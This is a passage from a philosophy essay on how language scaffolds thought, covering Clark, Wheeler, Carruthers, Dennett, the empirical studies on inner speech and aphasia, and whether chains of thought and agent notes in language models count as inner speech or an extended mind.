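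Clark (2005), in *Word, Niche and Super-Niche*, gives the example of the road-crossing rule that British children learn, which begins "look right, look left, look right again". The order of the words gives the order of the actions, so a child who can recite the rule can carry out the sequence. With enough practice, the child no longer needs to recite it. Lupyan and Bergen add that training such a habit without words can take a long time, whereas a few words can start the behaviour and make its purpose clear.

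Researchers in Vygotsky's tradition have found that children talk to themselves more when a task is harder, and that those who talk most tend to do better. These findings fit his account, but the children who talked most may also have been more motivated or more advanced in other ways.

### Clark's account of words as tools

Andy Clark, a British philosopher, extends this idea to adults. Clark (1998), in *Magic words*, compares language to instruments such as the slide rule, which turns a difficult calculation into the simple task of reading a position on a scale. In the same way, he argues, language changes a problem into one that the brain can handle more easily. Van Cranenburgh (2008), in *Language & Thought*, lists six ways in which Clark thinks it does so. Everyday examples of each might be:

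- Memory: a shopping list saves a person from having to remember every item.
- A simpler environment: a cook with labelled jars can find the cumin without opening them all.
- Coordination with less deliberation: friends who have agreed by email to meet at seven don't have to keep reconsidering the time.
- Control over the order of learning: what people can learn next depends on what they already know, so a teacher chooses which examples to present first.
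- Attention: a squash player reminds herself between shots to return to the middle of the court.
- Work on the ideas themselves: a writer can save half-formed ideas, move them next to each other and come back to them later.

The third item is the most directly relevant to planning. Once people put a plan into words, they can treat some choices as settled and focus on the rest.

Fodor could accept nearly all of this, because a list or a reminder can help even if the brain translates it. In his 2006 papers, Clark therefore looks for cases where the words themselves make a difference. In one experiment he cites, a chimpanzee called Sheba pointed to one of two plates of treats, and another chimpanzee received that plate. Sheba kept pointing to the larger pile even though the result visibly upset her. When the experimenters covered the treats and showed her numerals, which she had learned to read,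 she pointed to the smaller number and got the larger pile. The researchers think the numerals freed her from the pull of the food.

In another experiment, chimpanzees learned to associate one plastic shape with pairs of identical objects and another with pairs of different objects. They could then judge whether two pairs showed the same relation, a harder problem that chimpanzees without the training couldn't solve. Two cups and two shoes, for example, show the same relation because the objects within each pair match. The experimenters suggest that the trained animals recalled the shape for each pair and only had to compare the two shapes.

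These experiments show that learned symbols can change what an animal is able to do, even without grammar. They are weaker evidence about what happens in the animal's mind, because nobody observed the chimpanzees recalling the shapes, and the training may have helped simply by teaching them to notice sameness.

Clark's boldest proposal is that words can be components of a thought. Most people can picture exactly two toys but not exactly 98. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues that people think about numbers like 98 by combining an inborn sense of one, two and three, an equally basic sense of rough amounts, and learned number words, each of which they know stands for a different quantity. Clark suggests that most people represent exactly 98 with only the word, or a mental image of it, and a rough idea of where it falls between 1 and 200. The word would then be part of a "hybrid" thought,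 and the brain would not translate it into anything else. Clark doubts that he has this idea "even halfway right".

### Thoughts as objects for further thought

Words may also help people examine their own thinking. Clark argues in *Language, embodiment, and the cognitive niche* that when people put a thought into words, they create something they can then think about, even if they weren't already reflecting on the thought. Once it is in words, the thought stays fixed long enough to inspect.

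Suppose someone organising a concert decides to take the 8.40 train, collect the keys from a friend and open the hall by ten. With the plan in words, she can ask whether her friend will be at home that early, or whether the hall needs to open before she gets the keys. She can also notice that she usually allows too little time for trains. This thought is about her own planning, and it may lead her to change how she plans.

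Clark thinks words are especially useful for this because the brain's own memories are fluid. What a person recalls changes with the situation and with whatever else is in mind, which helps them adapt but makes a long line of reasoning harder to follow. Repeating a sentence brings the person back to roughly the same idea each time. In *Magic words*, Clark compares the way further thoughts collect around words to the way a mangrove's roots can trap mud until an island forms around them.

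Wheeler doubts that only language can keep a thought stable. An animal's inner states could be just as stable if they consist of reusable parts and each part contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. Rats and pigeons might have such states, though they would need other abilities to think about their own thoughts. Wheeler adds that Clark could retreat to the weaker claim that humans happen to keep their thoughts stable through language. That claim would be enough for planning.

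### How Carruthers and Dennett differ from Clark

The philosopher Peter Carruthers proposes a more specific role for language. In his view, the mind contains many separate systems, each handling one kind of information. One might track the shape of a room and another its colours. A sentence can combine their results, as "left of the blue wall" combines a direction with a colour. Carruthers thinks the grammar of natural language makes this combination possible, and that the sentence need not be conscious. He presents this as a fact about how human minds are built, so he allows that another kind of mind could combine information differently.

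Clark objects that Carruthers assumes too much division within the mind. If the brain's systems can already share information, they don't need sentences to combine it. Words could still help by directing a person's attention to a combination of features they would otherwise overlook. Both philosophers therefore expect language to help people combine information, but they disagree about why.

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher, thinks that language changes the brain itself. The brain does many things at once, and he argues that learning a language trains part of it to work in sequence, as if it were running a new program. Clark thinks the brain works much as it did before, but with words to work on. He admits that the two accounts are hard to separate. One way to do so would be to study people who lose their language as adults, since the benefits of language could survive its loss if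 it had made a lasting change to the brain, but not if words were only a tool.

Clark does take up another of Dennett's suggestions, that many processes compete to produce what a person says, and that some of them start from words that come to mind more or less at random. This differs from the natural picture of someone inside the head who has a complete thought and then chooses words for it. On Dennett's view, inner speech would help create thoughts as well as express them. Clark compares it to struggling to formulate an idea in writing, which feels quite different from noting down something already clear. Baddeley's phonological loop, by comparison, keeps already chosen words available by repeating them.

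### Otto's notebook, step by step

When a person silently thinks of the word "ninety-eight", everything involved is still inside the head. Clark and Chalmers (1998) make the much stronger claim in *The Extended Mind* that a mind can include things outside the body.

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees by pressing a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit, not only to position it. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would call a process part of thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it that when it happens outside.

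Their main example concerns two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide what she did.
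2. Information counts as a belief because of the role it plays in a person's life, wherever it happens to be.
3. The information in Otto's notebook plays the same role for him as Inga's memory does for her.
4. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.
5. The notebook is outside Otto's body, so part of what makes up his belief is outside his body too.

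Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inward but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street, so he walks there instead. They argue that if the two men's beliefs were entirely in their heads, both would believe the same thing.

The argument applies only to writing that is used in certain ways. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's notebook. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he trusts what he reads without checking, and he accepted the information when he wrote it down. They aren't sure that the fourth is necessary. By these standards, a diary that someone uses for every appointment might hold part of that person's mind, but a plan scribbled on an envelope and forgotten would not.

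One could object that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns where the museum is when he looks. Clark and Chalmers find this needlessly complicated, because it adds the same extra step to the explanation of almost everything Otto does. They also reject the idea that reading is too indirect a form of access, since a person whose memory worked slowly would still have beliefs. But the longer explanation has some use, because it predicts that Otto will say he doesn't know the way if he is asked while his notebook is out of reach. Clark and Chalmers would answer that Inga can't use her memory while she is asleep, and we still say she has her beliefs.

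Critics of the extended mind, including Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, raise a different objection, which Clark presents as a dilemma. Either a written symbol is only an input to thinking, like anything else a person sees, or it contributes to thinking because the brain has translated it into something internal. In both cases, what happens inside the head explains the person's present thinking, and the notebook adds nothing to that explanation.

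Clark replies that the brain can use a symbol without copying everything the symbol does. In his example, a person uses a number word but may have no inner equivalent of exactly 98. He also argues that understanding can't always require translation, because the brain would then have to translate the inner code into another code, and so on without end. At some point, a representation must guide what a person does without being translated.

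This answers the second half of the dilemma better than the first. In another of Clark's comparisons, a gardener's muscles don't reproduce the work of a spade, but she digs better with the spade than without it. It doesn't follow that the spade is part of her. A critic can likewise accept that Otto finds the museum with the help of his notebook and still treat the notebook as something he uses. The example of 98 also gives limited support to the extended mind, because a silent word is inside the head.

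The outcome of this dispute matters little to a person who plans on paper, because both sides agree that the notebook affects what Otto does and that he would do much worse without it.

### Wheeler's objection about silent speech

In his 1997 book *Being There*, Clark wrote that language helps the brain but "does not profoundly alter the brain's own basic modes of representation and computation". The philosopher Michael Wheeler agrees with much of Clark's account but argues in *Is Language the Ultimate Artefact?* that this claim can't be right about silent speech.

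In Wheeler's example of long multiplication, a person with pen and paper doesn't need to hold the layout of the sum in mind because the columns are on the page. Clark thinks the brain only has to recognise and complete familiar patterns, such as 7 times 8. Some people can do the same sum in their heads. If their brains are using the same process, Wheeler argues, something in the brain must stand in for the written figures and have whatever structure the process depended on. Likewise, someone who silently rehearses "if the shop is shut, go to the bank first" needs an inner stand-in that keeps the order and grammar of the words, or at least the parts of them that matter.

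So language does change how the brain represents things, even if the brain processes them as before. Wheeler doesn't conclude that Fodor was right, because people could acquire these inner sentences by learning a language rather than being born with them.

In his 2006 papers, Clark describes silent words as shallow images of real ones, and he still denies that they reorganise the brain's basic workings. This account seems adequate for a single word like "ninety-eight", but it is less convincing for a plan with conditions and a fixed order, since a person who remembered the words without their structure could easily go to the wrong place first. Wheeler's objection is therefore strongest for the inner speech that people use in planning.

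Munroe, in *Talking to Ourselves*, goes further than Clark. He argues that inner speech is the only medium in which people can think about certain abstract things, such as the number 523. People can't see or touch a number as they can a dog, so they depend on the words for it. Munroe doesn't think all thought works this way. He cites several reviews of brain-imaging studies in which language areas were the most likely to become more active when people dealt with abstract concepts. This evidence supports a weaker claim than his, because a brain area can be active during a task without being necessary for it.

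### Finding a corner while repeating speech

One way to test whether people need words for a task is to have them do it while a second task occupies their language abilities. Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) did this in a study that both Clark and Carruthers use as evidence.

The task was to find a hidden object in a rectangular room after being turned around until disoriented. Suppose one short wall is blue and the object is in a corner with the blue wall on the left and a long wall on the right. The shape of the room narrows the search to two diagonally opposite corners, which both have a short wall on the left. The colour narrows it to the two corners that touch the blue wall, so both clues are needed to identify the right corner.

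Infants who couldn't yet talk used the shape of the room but ignored the colour, so they searched equally in two opposite corners. Older children and adults usually combined shape and colour. Among children, the only good predictor of success was whether they combined words for place and colour in their own speech, and measures of intelligence didn't predict it.

The researchers then had people repeat speech heard through headphones while they attempted the same kind of problem. They could no longer combine the clues. They could still solve the problem when they repeated a rhythm with their hands instead, although the rhythm task placed at least as heavy a load on working memory. General distraction therefore seems unlikely to explain the failure.

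Carruthers would expect this result if people need a sentence to combine the shape with the colour. Clark would expect it too, because people might need words to direct their attention to both clues. The result doesn't distinguish between their views. It is harder for Fodor to explain, because the inner code he proposes should be able to combine the clues without English. But he could reply that people remember the corner with a silent note such as "left of the blue wall", and that hearing and repeating other speech disrupts the note. Language would then be a memory aid for a thought that people could have without it.

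The task also involves a single choice, so it reveals little about planning a sequence of actions. A more direct test is to block inner speech, by having people repeat words, while they plan several moves or switch between tasks. If people use silent words to keep track of the next step, as Vygotsky and Clark suggest, this should harm performance most when there are many steps and no visible reminders of them, and less when the routine is practised. If inner speech merely accompanies thinking, repeating words should do no more harm than an equally demanding task without words.

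A simulation by Clowes and Morse illustrates how words might help with switching. They evolved simple agents that heard one of four commands and had to move a shape up, down, left or right. Agents that could not repeat the command internally never learned all four tasks, because getting better at one made them worse at another. Those that could repeat it did better, and those that could also choose when to repeat it did best. All the agents had some general memory, so the benefit came from the separate channel for words. Clark suggests that repeated words might similarly stop a person's goals from interfering with one another. He calls this pure speculation, and the simulation shows only that such a mechanism could work.

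### Exact and approximate sums in two languages

Dehaene and colleagues (1999) tested their account of number on people who spoke both Russian and English. The participants practised 12 sums with two-digit numbers, written as words in one of their languages, and chose between two answers each time. In the exact version, the answers were close together, so participants had to know the correct one. In the approximate version, the answers were far apart, so a rough idea was enough. For a simpler sum such as "four plus five", the exact choices might be nine and seven, and the approximate ones eight and three.

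After training the participants, the researchers tested them on the same sums in both languages. People answered exact sums much faster in the language they had practised in, but the language made no difference on approximate sums. Clark takes this as support for hybrid thoughts, because people apparently stored the exact answers in the words of one language and the approximate amounts in some other form.

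Dehaene's group also describes a patient with severe damage to the left side of the brain who couldn't tell whether 2 + 2 is 3 or 4, but reliably rejected 9. In the group's brain scans of healthy people, exact sums activated areas on the left involved in speech, while approximate sums activated areas on both sides involved in vision and space.

Together, these results make it likely that people use language for some exact arithmetic. But the training experiment supports a narrower claim than Clark's conclusion. After much practice, people may remember "nine" as the reply to a familiar question, as schoolchildren remember their multiplication tables. If so, the experiment shows how they store an answer, but not whether they need words to work out a new one. Brain damage that affects language can also affect other abilities, so the patient may have had two separate problems.

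The results don't count much against Fodor's view, since he had already accepted that people might do some arithmetic with number symbols. They are stronger evidence against a pure translation view, on which the language of training shouldn't matter once people have understood the sums. They give little support to Carruthers's account, because the participants didn't have to combine the outputs of different mental systems.

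### What survives severe aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage. It is a stronger test of whether thought needs language than blocking inner speech for a few minutes, because some people with aphasia lose nearly all their ability to produce and understand sentences. Many of them still think well about shapes and space, and manage their daily lives.

The British researcher Rosemary Varley studied one such man in detail. He could neither produce nor understand sentences. He had great difficulty with verbs, had lost all the words for mental states, such as "believe" and "want", and was left with mostly nouns. Yet he drove a car and looked after his family's finances. He communicated through single words and mime, and when given instructions in the same way, he passed standard tests of whether a person can recognise that someone else has a false belief. He also passed tests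 of deception and of reasoning about causes.

This is good evidence against the claim that adults need sentences for all complex thought. It also counts against the idea, which Clark mentions sympathetically, that people reason about others' beliefs using sentences such as "she thinks that the keys are in the drawer". The man could no longer form such a sentence but could still work out what another person wrongly believed.

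Fodor's view explains this easily, since damage to a person's English would leave Mentalese intact. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues argue that language is mainly a means of communication, which also explains it easily. On a purely communicative view, language carries thoughts between people, and thinking takes place in other systems. Most of what the man could still do is consistent with that view.

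Vygotsky's and Dennett's accounts can also accommodate the case. The man had spoken normally for years before his injury, and language may have helped him develop abilities that later survived without it. Someone who had never learned a language would be a harder test for both accounts. But such people have usually also missed much of what others learn through conversation, so any difficulty they have could come from a lack of teaching rather than a lack of words to think with.

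The case is more of a problem for Carruthers than for Clark, because driving and handling money require combining several kinds of information. Carruthers could reply that the tasks were familiar, or that the man's remaining nouns were enough. Clark never claimed that all thinking needs words. He can also point out that the man still had some words, and that household finances come with written figures, which are also symbols that a person can use as tools.

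The man's everyday life provides some evidence about planning, but it is imprecise. Paying the bills takes some foresight, though a monthly routine may require few new decisions. His success shows that a person can manage such tasks with very little language, but not whether he planned as far ahead or as reliably as he had before.

### How often people talk to themselves

If inner speech is important for thinking, people who rarely use it might think differently. Asking people how often they talk to themselves is unreliable, because few keep track. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gave volunteers headphones that beeped at random moments during the day. At each beep, they noted what was in their minds, and he interviewed them about it later.

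Most of the volunteers reported inner speech at more than half of the beeps. Apart from people with schizophrenia, everyone reported it at least sometimes, at between 7% and 80% of beeps. Many also reported visual images and feelings. The groups were small, and some people may have described their thoughts in words afterwards because they assumed that thinking must be verbal.

The person at 7% evidently spent most of the day thinking without noticing any words, which counts against the everyday belief that thinking is talking to oneself. Words may still have been important to that person, who might have used them mainly for the hardest problems. Researchers in Vygotsky's tradition would expect this, since children talk to themselves more when a task gets difficult. The person at 80% may have been talking silently through thoughts that didn't need words.

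Reports like these can't directly test Carruthers's or Clark's theories, because both allow words to help a person who isn't aware of them. Carruthers thinks that the mind can build a sentence's grammar without its sound, and that a thought in this form stays unconscious. Clark suggests that people may retrieve words unconsciously to direct their attention. Someone who almost never notices an inner voice could still depend on language to find the right corner of the room. To find out, researchers would have to test that person on the task while they repeat someone else's speech.

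## Do these accounts of language fit language models?

Clark, Carruthers and Dennett were explaining what language does for people, who can see, move and remember before they learn to talk. A language model learns mostly from text. Some philosophers still compare language models with people, but in different ways. In one comparison, a whole language model might supply the inner speech of a larger system that sees and acts through other components. In another, the model might be the thinker and its chain of thought the inner speech.

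### A language model as one part of a larger system

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner (2025) argues that the larger system is a better candidate for a mind than the language model by itself. He thinks the model is a poor candidate because it has learned from millions of writers with different views and lacks lasting memories, stable goals and the control needed for long plans. If someone insults a chatbot, it may reply angrily, but deleting the insult from the prompt removes every trace of it. He admits that this description fits older models better than recent ones.

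According to Buckner, language helps perception, memory, imagination and other faculties work together in people. A language model could do the same for a system of several neural networks by describing what the other networks detect in terms of causes and goals, leaving out irrelevant detail. The text could also hold plans and records of past mistakes, and people and every component of the system could use it. Because the model writes one token at a time, it would put the results of many parallel processes into a single sequence. Buckner connects this with a 1988 proposal by Paul Smolensky, a pioneer of neural networks, that a slow system for following explicit rules could run on top of fast pattern recognition.

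Google's Inner Monologue robot is his clearest example. One component describes the scene in words, another reports whether an action succeeded, and a language model uses these reports to choose the next action. When told to put blocks into bowls of a different colour, the model wrote out a goal for each block and worked through them. When a block was too heavy to lift and the system received a hint about the cause, the model proposed finding a lighter one.

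Buckner's other examples include:

- Tree of Thoughts, in which a language model proposes and rates steps while a search program explores them. In the Game of 24, the player has to make 24 from four numbers. From 2, 4, 6 and 8, for instance, 4 − 2 = 2, 6 × 8 = 48 and 48 ÷ 2 = 24. The system solved 74% of these puzzles, compared with 7.3% for GPT-4 alone.
- LMA3, which invents its own goals in a simulated kitchen, such as cooking two orange ingredients.
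- Voyager, which plays Minecraft by writing small programs, saves the ones that work and combines them later.
- A simulated town of 25 characters, each with a private memory in text, who planned and held a Valentine's Day party.

These systems show that text can coordinate a complex program. They are weaker evidence that words improve other abilities, because in most of them the language model already receives the world as text. Voyager, for example, reads its location and inventory instead of looking at the screen. Only the robot clearly connects words to separate systems for seeing and moving. It did better than rival robots, but they differed from it in more than their use of words.

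Buckner doesn't claim that all reasoning needs inner speech. He cites work by Nedergaard and Lupyan in which people who reported little inner speech did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but not noticeably worse at switching between tasks. He also discusses the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan's objection that if inner speech is only the imagined sound of words, other parts of the mind would still have to interpret it before using it. The objection is a smaller problem for a chain of thought, since the same network writes and reads the text. It matters more for Buckner's larger system, whose components may have learned from quite different data. He thinks experiments could show whether these components can make good use of one another's text.

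### What language models suggest about language and thought

Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, treats the development of AI as an experiment on what language contributes to thinking. He argues that only systems with extensive training on language reason well across many subjects. For example, when asked what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg, GPT-4o answered that it would roll towards the low side and might fall off. Networks trained without language can excel at board games or face recognition, but they can't reason about a comparable range of subjects.

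Rothschild argues that language leaves out most of the detail that makes prediction hard. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits. He estimates that a 15-second video of the theft takes up about 12 million, most of which encode details like the look of the street. There are also far fewer possible next words than possible next frames, so a network can learn to predict text with much less computation.

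But text also contains what people have already worked out, including explanations, arguments and experimental results, so a model trained on it gets more than a compact format. Rothschild acknowledges that language models can't learn the language separately from the information expressed in it, and adds that children can't either. His evidence more clearly supports the claim that training on human text is valuable than the claim that compression is the reason.

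The argument also doesn't show that a model has to write its reasoning down. In a note from May 2026, Rothschild says that reasoning models support his conclusions. They do show that writing can help, but models such as Coconut can also carry out reasoning steps without words. A model may need language to learn to reason, but not to store intermediate results. Rothschild counts the small amount of information in a token as an advantage, while designers of latent reasoning see it as a limit to remove. Both could be right, because a limited choice of words makes prediction easier to learn, while a vector can keep several possibilities open during a search.

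Rothschild also uses language models against Fodor's argument for an inborn inner code. A language model starts training without such a code and still learns to draw sensible conclusions in English. Fodor could reply that it hasn't learned what the words mean. Rothschild avoids this dispute by counting a system as reasoning if it produces reasonable conclusions, whether or not it has mental states.

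He is cautious about applying this to people, who have much more inborn structure than a language model and encounter far less text. He thinks language may make some kinds of inference much easier without being necessary for them. This is compatible with the abilities of Varley's patient, who had lost almost all his grammar.

### Testing a model for inner speech

In *Might text-davinci-003 have inner speech?*, Mann and Gregory questioned an OpenAI model from 2022. They defined inner speech as internal representations with linguistic structure that an agent generates and can access. To test for it, they asked the model to give only the last word of an answer, since a person would probably say the earlier words silently.

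The model answered "Armstrong" when asked for the first man on the moon, but "Bells" instead of "sleigh" when asked for the last word of the second line of "Jingle Bells". It answered correctly that "dog" rhymes with "log", but incorrectly that "vitabi" does not rhyme with "wasabi". Its output also included a claim to have inner speech, but this is poor evidence because the model was trained to continue human conversations. Mann and Gregory conclude that the model has inner speech only on a very generous reading of the results.

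They were looking for hidden speech in a model that had to answer immediately. A current reasoning model could write out the line first and then read "sleigh" from it. Its chain of thought would have linguistic structure, and the model would generate the text and have access to it. Whether this counts as inner speech under their definition would then depend on whether the text is internal and the model is an agent.

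The form of the text also raises doubts. Gaskin (2024) points out that language models learn from written language, whereas inner speech is often abbreviated. He cites a 1990 estimate that inner speech, written out in full, would run to about 4,000 words per minute. A chain of thought in complete sentences is more like a student's written working. GPT-6 Astra's compressed notes on ARC-AGI-3 look more like inner speech in this respect, though a similar style doesn't show that the mechanism is similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* entry lists as an open question whether human inner speech is a form of speech, a form of thought, both or neither.

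### How a model's text differs from a person's words

Clark's account fits language models well in one respect. A forward pass corresponds to the pattern-recognising brain, and written steps reduce a long problem to ones that a single pass can solve, as they did on the star graphs.

The comparison is weaker for how words acquire their use. A child can attach "blue" to something she can already see, and the chimpanzee Sheba could see the treats before she used numerals to choose between them. A model trained only on text has no such earlier experience for the words to organise. Models that also learn from images are closer to the human case, but they usually still learn from huge amounts of text.

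Intermediate words may still help a model combine what it has learned. Buckner describes a proposal by Prystawski, Li and Goodman that a chain of thought connects facts that rarely appear together in training. Suppose many training texts mention a village with its river, and others mention the river with the sea it flows into, but none mentions the village with the sea. By writing the river's name, the model can use the two associations it has learned to connect the village to the sea.

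Buckner also suggests that filler tokens might help explain why people pause or say "um". This comparison seems weak, because a pause lets a brain carry out more steps in sequence, which filler tokens such as dots don't let a transformer do.

Otto has to look at his notebook to get at his memory, whereas a language model receives its own reasoning, a user's question and the contents of a file in the same way, as tokens in its context window. This makes the boundary between remembering something and being told it much less clear for a model. Some boundary remains, because training can teach a model to treat text differently according to where it appears, as Pai and Xian's results suggest.

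Inner speech also fades within seconds unless the person repeats it. Tokens stay exactly as the model wrote them until the harness removes them, so in this respect they are more like writing on paper. A model doesn't have to rehearse a plan to keep it. Clark valued this steadiness in words, but it also preserves mistakes and outdated values.

### Is a scratchpad outside the model?

The answer depends on what we count as the model.

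| If the system is | Chain of thought in the context window | Notes in a file |
|---|---|---|
| The weights (the network's learned parameters) | Outside | Outside |
| The running process | Inside | Outside until the harness loads them |
| The agent with its files | Inside | Inside |

The weights do nothing until a computer runs them, and they don't change while a model works on a problem, so they can't store its progress. A running process has a current state, and the text is an essential part of it. If someone deleted the chain of thought and everything computed from it, the process would have to start again. An agent can stop, lose its context and resume from a file, so the file is part of the agent too.

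In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, Trott separates a bare language model from the software around it for similar reasons. David Chalmers, who wrote "The Extended Mind" with Clark, argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. This entity is closest to the running process. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) finds the question interesting but thinks searching for a physical location is a dead end.

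The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything in a conversation lasts long enough to be a companion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his example of a chatbot whose successive replies come from data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas. Birch thinks that only the written record connects these replies, and that this is not the kind of continuity a persisting mind needs.

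Keeling and Street disagree with Birch about where the character exists. They argue that it exists in the exchange between the user and the model, so different computers can contribute to one character. Their argument depends on Daniel Dennett's view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them lets us predict its behaviour efficiently and reliably. They claim only that their conclusion is plausible.

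A plan needs much less continuity than a mind does. In KC and Budathoki's handover experiments, one model could often continue work that another had left unfinished, which doesn't require a mind to carry over between them.

### Who consults the notebook?

Even if we draw the boundary at the running process, a file outside it might still form part of an extended mind. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) examined this possibility in *ChatGPT, extended* using Digital Andy, a GPT-3.5 chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. For each question, an app searches a database of 58 of Clark's publications and puts the most relevant passages into the prompt. The chatbot's ability to say anything about Clark's cat, Lolo, depended on whether the app searched by paragraph or by longer section.

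One difficulty with the comparison to Otto is that the model could already supply some of the database's content on its own. When told only to impersonate Clark, it could explain who Otto was without any retrieved passages. Smart and colleagues don't think such overlap rules out an extended mind, as long as the model uses what the app retrieves. Inga could look up the museum's address in a notebook even if she also remembered it.

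They think it is a more serious problem that the app decides when to search. Otto opens his own notebook, whereas Digital Andy passively receives whatever the app provides. The paper therefore concludes that Digital Andy isn't an extended system, though its authors differ on how much weight to give this point. An agent that decides when to search would avoid the problem.

By this test, a model that writes its own chain of thought and uses it straight away resembles Otto, and so does an agent that opens its task list when it loses track. If the harness instead inserts the same list at every step, the agent is more like Digital Andy, even though the words in its context may be identical.

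### Which of these claims can experiments test?

Several claims about scaffolding predict how a model will behave. If Prystawski and colleagues are right, writing should help most when two facts never occur together in the training data but each occurs with the same third fact. Researchers could test this by training models on texts that differ only in this respect. To test Clark's suggestion that repeated words keep goals from interfering with one another, they could have one agent restate its current goal while it switches between tasks, and have a control agent write an equally long sentence about something else.

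Researchers could test Buckner's proposal by building two robots with the same cameras, arms and planning network. One robot's components would exchange sentences, and the other's would exchange learned vectors that carry the same amount of information. If language has a special advantage, the robot that uses sentences should adapt better to new tasks.

Rothschild says a system without any training on language would prove him wrong if, for example, it continued videos in a way that showed a good grasp of causes, numbers and people's aims, or if it learned new games as quickly as people do. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count against him, because Astra is a language model.

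Other claims are about how to describe behaviour that everyone expects. Deleting an agent's notes won't settle whether they were part of its mind, because someone who regards them as a tool also expects the agent to do worse without them. Calling a chain of thought "inner speech" adds no prediction unless it comes with a claim about what the words do. Keeling and Street's view is partly testable, because researchers can measure how well attributed beliefs predict a conversation, but no measurement can show that predictive success is enough for having a mind.

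The choice of description still matters when researchers report what a model can do. For example, Astra's two well-known scores on ARC-AGI-3 measure the model together with a harness, not the weights alone.
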